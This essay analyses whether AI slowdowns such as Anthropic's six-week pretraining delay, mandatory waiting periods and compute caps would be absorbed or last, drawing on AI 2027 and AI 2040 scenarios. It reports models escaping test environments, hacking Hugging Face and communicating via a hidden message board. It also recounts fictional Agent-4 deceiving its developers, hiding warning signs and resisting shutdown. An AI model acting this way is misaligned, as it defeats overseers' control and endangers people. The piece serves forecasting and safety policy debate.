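A large language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, in *pretraining*, and then to follow instructions, solve problems and carry out tasks, in *post-training*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, which is how reliably it behaves as people intend. ABC News reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

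*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A day later, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reported a model estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The model belongs to the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, which forecasts AI progress and writes scenarios about it. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

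Amodei is describing how the delay affects Anthropic, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive. A six-week delay takes away nearly half of a three-month lead, so it can set the company back significantly and still hardly change when those capabilities arrive.

Lifland's estimate assumes that research and development continue during the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods, post-training their existing models, and using those models to help with the research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think post-training alone may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, the next pretraining run is only one of several routes to dangerous capabilities, and researchers can pursue the others during the six weeks.

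The postponed run can also make up some of the lost time, because it will start with better methods and more chips. Suppose the run would have taken 100 days if it had started in November, better methods cut the computing it needs by a factor of three each year, and the chips available for it grow 2.8-fold a year. If it starts 42 days later, in January, it takes only 78 days and finishes 20 days late instead of 42. The chip growth rate comes from a variant of the AI Futures model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026). The other numbers are only for illustration.

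If the two-to-three-day estimate is right, 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks persists as a delay to dangerous capabilities. The exact share depends on what Anthropic does with the time. Two commenters on StanislavKrym's post discussed this without evidence from inside the company. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would now use its computing power to post-train them, as it might have done anyway. The other replied that using a public announcement as cover for racing ahead would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

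These forecasts are also sensitive to their assumptions. AI research requires judging which experimental results will lead to something useful in the real world, and ronbodkin assumes that AI will get better at this much more slowly than the AI Futures Project does. That one assumption moves the date when AI can do nearly all office work from June 2027 to February 2029. Lifland's delay of two to three days is the difference between the dates from two runs of one model, and it may be more reliable than either date because the same errors affect both. But if new capabilities depend more on fresh pretraining than the model assumes, the real delay will be longer.

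### One late start or a standing rule

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. He recommends that the law set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated such rules with the AI Futures model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of capping the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable.

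| Change | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
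| Research computing capped at 15 per cent from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

A two-week wait has a much larger effect in these estimates than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself. Its effect grows with the horizon, from two weeks at the first milestone to more than five at superintelligence. Even so, Gould and Bostock consider 126 days disappointing, since Amodei had written of gaining "even an extra year or two". The wait delays progress so little because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

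Larsen and colleagues describe another way a slowdown could lose its effect. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits to pretraining, based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies could keep discovering better methods while the limit held. If one company then broke the agreement, or everyone relaxed it, the unused discoveries would let AI catch up very quickly, perhaps nearly to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support such a limit, because the time gained before the catch-up is useful and the limit might last. They would prefer a version that also restricts the discovery of new methods.

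### The nearest rival

Even if Anthropic loses the full six weeks, the world's most advanced AI may not arrive six weeks later. Suppose Anthropic would have reached some capability today, and its nearest rival will get there in *g* weeks. If Anthropic delays by *d* weeks, the capability arrives after *d* weeks or *g* weeks, whichever is shorter. The frontier therefore slips by at most

min(*d*, *g*)

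A six-week delay at Anthropic sets the frontier back two weeks if a rival is two weeks behind. If the rival is three months behind, the frontier slips by the full six weeks, unless Anthropic makes up some of the time. The delay does not affect the frontier if the two companies are level or Anthropic is behind.

The formula assumes that the rival arrives on the same date whatever Anthropic does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this for China in *How to pace the US frontier*. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and could steal American methods, so a slower American frontier would slow them too. Suppose a Chinese company is two weeks behind and is delayed by half a week for every week the American companies stop. If all the American companies stop for six weeks, the frontier is delayed by five weeks, instead of the two it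 would be if the Chinese company weren't slowed. But if only Anthropic stops, Chinese companies can keep learning from OpenAI.

A lead measured in months may also be a poor predictor of who would win a longer race. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is its computing power, which is about nine times as great and should speed up research more and more as AI takes over more of the work. If that is right, the United States could slow down for a while and recover its lead later, and the slowdown would have little lasting effect on the balance between the two countries.

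### What else the delay might change

Amodei hopes that one company's example will change what others do, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In August, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, similarly argued that if one company pauses, it becomes easier for the next one to pause.

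On 18 August OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this pause had lasted several weeks and followed two incidents that came to light in late July. It therefore probably began before OpenAI's announcement, which may have influenced Anthropic's decision to disclose the pause but not the pause itself.

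Anthropic's summer pause also diverted staff from their usual work. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave pretraining researchers security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around safeguards to reach the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

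These pauses came close together, but each company had its own reasons, because each had models that had escaped its control. Similarly, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI should become, but they are very unlikely to have conceived it in an afternoon as a response. A better test of Amodei's claim would be a company that slowed down shortly after a rival slowed down, without having had an incident of its own.

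A company's example could also have the opposite effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic tries to lead the race in order to influence the other companies, and that its lead also encourages them to go faster. A six-week delay might relieve some of that pressure, or it might tempt a rival to use the time to get ahead.

The delay's effect on law could matter more. Lifland estimates that a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. If Anthropic's delay made such a law 5 percentage points more likely, the expected gain would be about three days, as much as the delay achieves directly. Making the 15 per cent cap on research computing 1 percentage point more likely would achieve the same gain. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could be negative if legislators took the delay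 as a sign that companies can regulate themselves. Congress was also already paying attention. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, notes that the leader of the House Democrats had promised in September to make AI regulation a top priority if the party won a majority, as it then did. The essay's detailed proposals for a law may well influence Congress more than the delay does, and Amodei could have published them without the delay.

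### When research speeds itself up

A change to the speed of research could have very different effects from a late start. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reported on Anthropic's progress after examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

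If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, a small gain now can lead to larger gains later. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which a more capable model does more research, which adds to the total research effort and so produces a still more capable model. Davidson's key question is whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing.

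Suppose something raises research effort by 10 per cent, and the better models that result raise it by another 7 per cent, then 4.9 per cent, and so on. These gains add up to about 33 per cent, so the original change grows for a while and then levels off. If instead each gain is 1.2 times the one before, the second is 12 per cent and the third 14.4, and the change compounds until something such as a shortage of chips limits it. Research at Anthropic could be twice as fast in either case. METR's finding shows that this feedback loop exists and is already substantial, but one measurement of speed cannot show whether later gains will be larger or smaller.

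How much of the acceleration belongs to the loop is in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 per cent, doubling computing alone speeds it up by 37 per cent, and doubling both doubles the rate of progress. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computing to test their ideas. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have done so, and that once this is counted, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If the rate of progress doubled overall, AI alone sped it up about 1.7 times by METR's figure of 80 per cent, but less than 1.4 times if its share was below half.

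Computing has to be paid for, which affects how long a change lasts. An early advantage in research can compound if it brings in money for more chips, but investors can stop this by withholding funding. An improvement that comes from the models themselves is harder to interrupt.

METR's report led Lifland and colleagues to forecast much earlier dates for AI that can replace a company's human researchers. All of them now think it will likely arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Before the report, even the most bullish of them gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

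A delay of the same length also sets capability back further when progress is faster. If Anthropic stopped all its research for six weeks and then continued exactly as before, every later milestone would come six weeks late. That delay would stay constant, but the difference in capability on a given day would grow as research accelerated, because six weeks would contain more and more progress. The delay Amodei announced has a much weaker effect, because only one part of the work stopped.

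### Nineteen days without two models

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to thirty days before release, and explicitly did not require companies to have a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could not use them again until 1 July.

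The change in the models' availability was absorbed in nineteen days. Customers had to find substitutes but had little time to form habits around them. Frankfurt, by comparison, had four decades to replace Berlin as Germany's air hub. Some customers may have decided never to depend on a single supplier again. Their contracts and spending would show whether they did, but total use of the models would not, because it was growing quickly anyway.

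The precedent could last much longer. Before 12 June, a company asked to hold back a model could assume that refusing would have little consequence. Afterwards it knew the Commerce Department was willing and able to take a leading model off the market. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

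OpenAI's compliance fits the idea that the precedent outlasted the interruption, but doesn't prove it. The administration had decided to seek early access to models before it forced anyone to withdraw one, so it would probably have made similar requests of OpenAI anyway. The withdrawal may have changed how companies respond to such requests. The clearest evidence would be a company that wanted to refuse but complied because of what had happened to Anthropic, and companies have little reason to disclose that. The Information reported in November that the government was also refusing to release information about the framework.

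The precedent could also disappear if a court ruled that export controls do not give the department this power, or if a new administration declined to use it. Congress could instead write the power into law, in which case the nineteen days would have become a lasting institution, or at least would look like the origin of one.

### Five days without a chief executive

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

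Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who had changed his mind, was one of them. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return.

The restoring force that reversed Altman's firing is unusually easy to identify. OpenAI's employees wanted him back, and many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, which it would not have been worth without its staff. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to quit believable, because they could all leave together without losing their work or salaries. Without that offer, the board might have held out longer, though the employees would still have had many other places to work.

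By the end of the month Altman and Brockman had their jobs back, and the share sale later went ahead. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024. Sutskever left OpenAI that May and soon co-founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, whom the old board had made interim chief executive, left in September and later founded an AI company too.

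The two new companies may not both be lasting effects of those five days, because Sutskever voted as he did after he had already lost confidence in Altman. A minimal rewrite of history would change only his vote. The three outside directors would then have been short of a majority, and Altman, Toner and McCauley would all have stayed, the last two at least for a time. Sutskever might well have left within a year or two anyway. The change of directors is a better candidate for a lasting effect, since nothing else was about to remove Toner and McCauley that weekend.

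The crisis probably also made the OpenAI board's power to dismiss a chief executive look weaker. The board still had that power on paper, but everyone now knew that the staff and the main investor could make it reverse the decision. The June withdrawal was also undone within weeks, but it made the government's power look stronger, because Anthropic had obeyed the government, which then let the models return.

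### A break-in and its substitutes

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI found out only afterwards that the models it was training had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board for months. Mowshowitz recounts that in August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause development, and warned that the Senate would act if they did not.

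If the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, some AI agent would very likely still have broken into an outside company's systems by the end of the year. The streetcar argument looks stronger here than it did for Sarajevo. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments that summer, and that some of them hacked into real systems. The companies were all giving capable agents difficult goals behind inadequate barriers, and that mistake didn't depend on the Hugging Face incident.

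But an incident can only cause a public reaction if people hear about it. According to Sanders's letter, Anthropic and Meta reported their own cases after internal reviews. If they carried out those reviews because of what had happened at OpenAI, their incidents were less independent than they look. Suppose three other companies had incidents that summer, each with a one-in-three chance of causing a similar public reaction if disclosed. If the companies would have discovered and disclosed them anyway, the chance that at least one would have caused such a reaction is about 70 per cent. If nobody would have looked without the break-in, the chance would have stayed close to zero until a victim noticed an intrusion and made it public.

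Parts of the response had other causes. Around the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. The incident was only one reason they were worried about where the technology was heading. In August, OpenAI locked down its new model, Astra, after a finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI had promised to respond to such a finding whether or not its agents had attacked anyone. Sanders also wrote because researchers had just used AI to create new viruses. A demand for tougher rules would therefore probably have come in 2026 even without the break-in, though perhaps some months later.

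The legal response was more closely tied to this one event. California sued OpenAI in November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a Google or Meta model had caused the first famous break-in, there might have been a similar lawsuit, but with a different defendant, different evidence and possibly a different result. The first court to decide such a case may influence how later courts treat AI companies, so it could matter for years which company's agents happened to be caught first.

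Without the break-in, OpenAI might also have taken longer to notice the message board. The models would have become more capable in the meantime, and the incident that eventually exposed the problem could have done more damage. When a catalyst is removed from history, its replacement may come later and be worse, which would also make the public reaction stronger.

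## How to argue the point in an AI scenario

An AI scenario is a story, usually with dates, about how AI might develop. If it splits into branches, the writer has to compare imagined futures with each other instead of with real history. The writer's claim still resembles a historian's claim about 1914, that one small difference would have led to a large and lasting one. The AI Futures Project has published two long scenarios of this kind, which branch in different ways.

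### Two votes in October 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 has its own goals and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety researchers find worrying signs but no proof, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of executives and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

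The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Two people changing their minds is about as small a change to history as a missed shot. In the "race" ending, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, people are starting to settle the solar system at about that time.

The race ending lasts because the AI's position keeps improving after the vote. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the warning signs. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which works out what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears, so the committee trusts it with more and more. One chance to turn back comes in November, when China offers large concessions for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. According to *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have regained control.

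In the slowdown ending, DeepCent has caught up by December, so two changed votes would probably not have been enough without a second, much larger decision. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's. The decision removes domestic rivals that might have repeated OpenBrain's mistake, and lets OpenBrain pull ahead of China again with safer methods.

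Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. They say the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and is not a recommendation. Because they chose its events to reach that outcome, it shows one way a vote to slow down could succeed, but not how often such a vote would succeed. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) compares the slowdown ending to a hail mary pass, the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

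*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variant from the AI Futures Project, changes two of the assumptions: two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, then spreads to other countries. The middle of the story is very different from *AI 2027*, but it ends much like the slowdown, with a treaty enforced by a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1.

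| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Variant with close rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments agree to a treaty that Consensus-1 will enforce | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Share of outer space for people and AI that serves them | None | Most | A quarter |
| Most people alive in 2031 | No | Yes | Yes |

The committee's vote makes no difference to whether Consensus-1 exists by 2030, but it greatly affects who is alive in 2031.

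The variant's author first tried two other endings, which ran into problems, and was surprised when the story came back to Consensus-1. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* leaves open whether this was a lack of imagination or an interesting fact about the world. A lack of imagination is hard to rule out, because the author had taken Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. The same problem arises when a language model's alternate histories keep leading to the First World War, since the model may just be repeating a familiar outcome.

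In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that, when they published, 2027 was the year they thought most likely for such AI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. The timing matters less for the branches than for the forecast. The variant's author expects many of the same events if the story starts in 2030 or 2035, because the events depend more on how fast AI improves once it automates research than on when it does so.

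### A deal that has to last until 2040

In July 2026 Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and colleagues published *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. Its branches are the policies a new American government could adopt in 2029, after AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast* lists them as racing, sabotage, slowdown, shutdown or a deal. The deal is Plan A, in which the United States and China slow down together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

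Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal is supposed to last because the two governments control the supply of new chips, move existing ones into data centres that each side can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI together. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

Alexander also discusses what could undo the deal. The treaty could collapse. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, although the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades. A country might also secretly use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips to build a dangerous AI, though the team thinks this would take more than a decade. And training needs less and less hardware, so eventually a few hidden computers might be enough.

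Replying to a critic in the comments on Mowshowitz's post, apparently one of the scenario's authors puts the chance that the deal dissolves or becomes seriously degraded before 2040 at about 50 per cent, and the chance that a secret project matches top human experts undetected by then at about 10 per cent. If the deal starts in 2029 and the risk is the same each year, 50 per cent is equivalent to about 6 per cent a year. The deal would then have a 28 per cent chance of lasting twenty years and a 4 per cent chance of lasting fifty. It only has to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, and these odds support Alexander's advice to finish that work within a decade or two.

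A deal that fails could leave the world worse off than no deal. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explains that companies would keep accumulating chips during the slowdown. If the deal then broke down, they would race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A therefore requires data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses. In effect, Kokotajlo wants the deal's failure to be absorbed rather than compound into a faster race. It is uncertain whether governments would destroy such valuable property in the middle of a crisis.

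Some critics doubt that the plan's restoring forces are as weak as the team thinks. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post argues that with millions of expert-level AIs at work, somebody would produce superintelligence within a few years, whatever the rules. Others think that China would refuse any deal that kept America ahead, so the branch would never start. Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the plan, criticizes its "selective optimism" because readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are forecasts. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement notes that the scenario leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, although American law might allow one and voters might like it.

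Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about the order of events, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to match it, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. His team puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and he gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

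### Eight steps

Someone who wants to argue that a change would be absorbed, persist or compound can go through the following steps:

1. Name the outcome and the date at which to judge it. Franz Ferdinand's survival might prevent a war in 1914 without preventing one by 1920. It is best to choose something that comes in amounts, such as the length of a delay, because a yes-or-no outcome can't compound.
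2. List the restoring forces, including rivals, substitutes and repeated catalysts. They vary greatly in strength. Elisha Gray could have replaced Alexander Graham Bell almost at once, but extra canals would have done little to replace America's railways.
3. List the compounding forces and explain where each one stops. Increasing returns kept typists on QWERTY, better AI models speed up the research that produces the next ones, and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models may have set a precedent. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming superiority. A writer who relies on this should estimate how long the lead takes to become overwhelming, because rivals can still respond until then.
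4. Ask why the outcome had not happened before, as historians do when they compare July 1914 with October 1913.
5. Estimate how often a replacement would come along, how likely each one is to succeed, and how long the window stays open. The catalyst formula turns these into a probability.
6. Count the separate routes back to the original course, and check whether they really are separate. A hundred ways to start a war amount to much less if one government has to agree to all of them.
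7. Give a probability for each of the three results. They should add up to 100 per cent, which stops a writer from calling the change both decisive and unlikely to matter.
8. Describe in advance a later observation that would count against the estimate. Thawing Lenski's old bacteria was informative because the rival explanations predicted different results.

"It would have happened anyway" has to meet the same standard of proof as "everything changed". Both describe a history that nobody has seen, and a long chain of doubtful steps is equally improbable whichever conclusion it supports. Someone who thinks another company would have made OpenBrain's mistake should be able to say what kind of company, roughly when, and why it would have ignored the warning.

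One way to prove this is to write the return as a scenario, in as much detail as the original change. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 Forecast Explained*, the AI Futures Project thinks most AI policies turn out not to work when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny". Stories in which a policy makes no difference should have to pass it too.

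### The October vote with numbers

In this example, the original course is the race ending, in which people lose control of AI in December 2027. The change is that two committee members vote the other way. The outcome is the date on which people lose control of the world's most capable AI, and the horizon is the end of 2030. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose the slowdown sets OpenBrain back six months. (In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only four months later in the slowdown ending than in the race ending, but OpenBrain has its rivals' chips by then.) The change is absorbed if less than half of that delay remains, so that people lose control less than three months later than they would have without the slowdown. It persists if they lose control between three months and a year later, and compounds if the delay is more than a year or they are still in control at the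 end of 2030.

The change could be absorbed, mainly because another project may make the same mistake. DeepCent is two months behind and has strong reasons to hurry, and several American companies are a little further back. The committee could also reverse its vote. But a slowdown gives researchers time to show that Agent-4 has been deceiving them. That evidence could persuade other companies and governments to be more careful, which would lengthen the delay.

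In the story, nobody lost control earlier because Agent-4 is the first model to plot against its developers. Agent-3 was dishonest but wasn't plotting against them. The safe years before 2027 are therefore poor evidence about how dangerous the next decision would be, just as a record of peaceful crises would be if no army could have mobilised at the time.

A first estimate assumes that the danger resumes in February 2028, when DeepCent has had two months to close the gap. It also assumes that, from then on, projects around the world decide four times a year whether to keep using an AI they have reason to distrust, and that each decision has a 25 per cent chance of ending in a loss of control. That makes λ*p* equal to 1 a year. By the catalyst formula, the chance of losing control is 1 − exp(−1/12), or 8 per cent, by the start of March and 1 − exp(−10/12), or 57 per cent, by the start of December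 2028. The change therefore has an 8 per cent chance of being absorbed, a 49 per cent chance of persisting and a 43 per cent chance of compounding.

| Version | Nearest rival | Decisions a year | Chance each goes wrong | Absorbed | Persists | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 2 months behind | 4 | 25% | 8% | 49% | 43% |
| Shared difficulty | 2 months behind | 4 | 5% or 45% | 8% | 39% | 53% |
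| Close rivals in a hurry | 1 month behind | 12 | 50% | 63% | 36% | Under 1% |
| Few rivals, all cautious | 2 months behind | 2 | 5% | 1% | 7% | 92% |

In the second version, the decisions are not independent. If every company trains its AI in a similar way, the same methods will tend to work everywhere or fail everywhere. Suppose the chance of a decision going wrong is equally likely to be 5 or 45 per cent for all of them, which still averages 25. Compounding is now the most likely result, because the delay will almost certainly compound if the methods work.

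The verdict changes in the third version. With rivals a month behind, three times as many decisions and even odds of disaster in each, the two votes most likely gain less than three months. The committee is the same, so a writer could describe its debate perfectly and still get the answer wrong. The verdict changes the other way in the fourth version, which is closest to the slowdown ending, where the president removes most of the rivals. The fourth version is more optimistic than that ending, because in *AI 2027* DeepCent does go on to trust an AI that betrays China.

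More rivals do not always make a change less likely to last. In the variant with close rivals, a competitor, Elaris Labs, builds an AI that its developers can trust, and the president gives it most of OpenBrain's chips. People keep control partly because there is another company to turn to. A writer who treats rivals only as restoring forces will miss this effect.

History could also return to its original course if the committee changed its mind. If there were an independent 10 per cent chance that it reversed its vote within a few weeks and people then lost control almost on schedule, the probability of absorption in the first estimate would rise from 8 to 17 per cent. That increase is larger than the contribution of all the rival projects by the start of March, so the committee's politics deserve as much attention as the race with China.

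*AI 2027* encourages readers to check its predictions later. They will never be able to compare both endings with reality, but the estimates behind those endings are easier to test. If ten companies in a row kept using an AI after a warning as serious as the one about Agent-4, and none lost control, a 25 per cent chance of disaster each time would look too high, because the chance of all ten avoiding disaster would then be only 6 per cent. If a company did slow down and a rival lost control within the next three months, that outcome would have had an 8 per cent chance under the first estimate, and its author should move towards the third.

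The first test is harder to apply if a disaster can be hidden. Agent-4 is dangerous largely because it conceals what it is doing, so ten companies that seem to have avoided disaster may not have. The test works only if investigators can examine the models well enough to tell whether they did.

### If AI could make a change permanent

Most changes have a long time to fade. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental work a human can) could remove that time. They argue that such AI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

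The argument starts from the reasons institutions normally change or collapse. Leaders die, their successors want different things, officials disobey, and outsiders or rebels take over. An institution run by AI could avoid each of these. It could store a complete record of an AI mind that holds its founding values, keep copies in many places and compare them to correct any errors. When a new question arose, it could restart the original mind and ask what those values required. It could staff its army and police with AIs that shared the values and checked one another for drift. If it already controlled most of the world's economic and military power, no human rebellion could defeat it, and only something like an alien civilisation might.

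Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. If it happened, a small early difference would only have to survive until then to become permanent. If restoring forces close a fifth of the remaining gap every year, lock-in after three years would permanently preserve 51 per cent of a gap that would otherwise have almost disappeared within a few decades.

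*AI 2027* contains two examples. Consensus-1's first duty is to enforce its treaty, whatever orders or retraining come later, and the new chips can't run anything else. In the slowdown ending, the committee that controls OpenBrain's AI could use it to end democracy and keep power indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this plausible, but think the committee might equally hand control back to Congress and the public. If it did keep power, who happened to be on the committee in 2027 could matter more than almost any earlier appointment.

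One objection is that someone has to want lock-in and be strong enough to impose it. Several powerful countries with different values would try to prevent one another from imposing it. They might still lock in a compromise, as the two AIs do with Consensus-1, but a compromise among many parties would probably reflect any one small change much less.

The argument also requires that people, or an AI, can give a successor exactly the values they intend. OpenBrain failed to do this. If they fail, the AI's own values might be locked in instead, as they are in the race ending. But if the AI can't control its successors' values either, those values would keep changing and none would be permanent. Even a perfect copy of the founders' values might not settle new questions, because the stored mind's answers could depend on how somebody described an unfamiliar situation to it.

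Another difficulty is that such an institution would have to be extremely reliable. As in Tarsney's model, the separate risks add up. If death, disobedience, rebellion and conquest each have a 1 per cent chance of ending an institution in a given year, its half-life is about 17 years. Removing three of them entirely raises this only to 69 years. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a combined annual risk of less than one in 1.4 million. Digital copying can achieve error rates far lower than that for stored data, but nobody has experience of a government that reliable.

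But even a modest chance of lock-in can account for most of a long-term estimate. Suppose a change has a 10 per cent chance of becoming locked in and otherwise has a half-life of twenty years. After two centuries, the chance that it still makes a difference is just over 10 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from lock-in. Writers whose scenarios end in 2030 can mostly ignore this argument, but a claim that an event in 2027 will matter in 2300 depends on it or on something very similar.

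### Are the probabilities invented?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows whether a company in OpenBrain's position would have a 25 per cent chance of disaster. No record of such decisions exists, so the figure is a guess, and using it in a formula does not make it evidence. A reader may remember "43 per cent" and forget that it was calculated from a guess.

The objection is fair, and it applies to the scenario writers' own figures. *Additional Research for Plan A* reports that many people on the team had different intuitions about secret projects, and that they remain substantially uncertain. Yet the 10 per cent chance that a secret project succeeds under Plan A sounds like a shared result. A range would have shown the disagreement and uncertainty better than a single figure.

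A scenario still depends on assumptions when its writer leaves out the numbers. A story in which the committee votes to slow down and people are still in control at the end of 2030 depends on an assumption about every rival in between. If the danger resumes in February 2028, a writer who is 95 per cent confident in that ending must assume an average of no more than one disaster every 57 years. A writer who is 95 per cent sure that the vote would have delayed disaster by less than three months must assume about 36 disasters a year, or one every ten days. Both writers may be claiming something more extreme than they intended, and they would not notice without doing the arithmetic.

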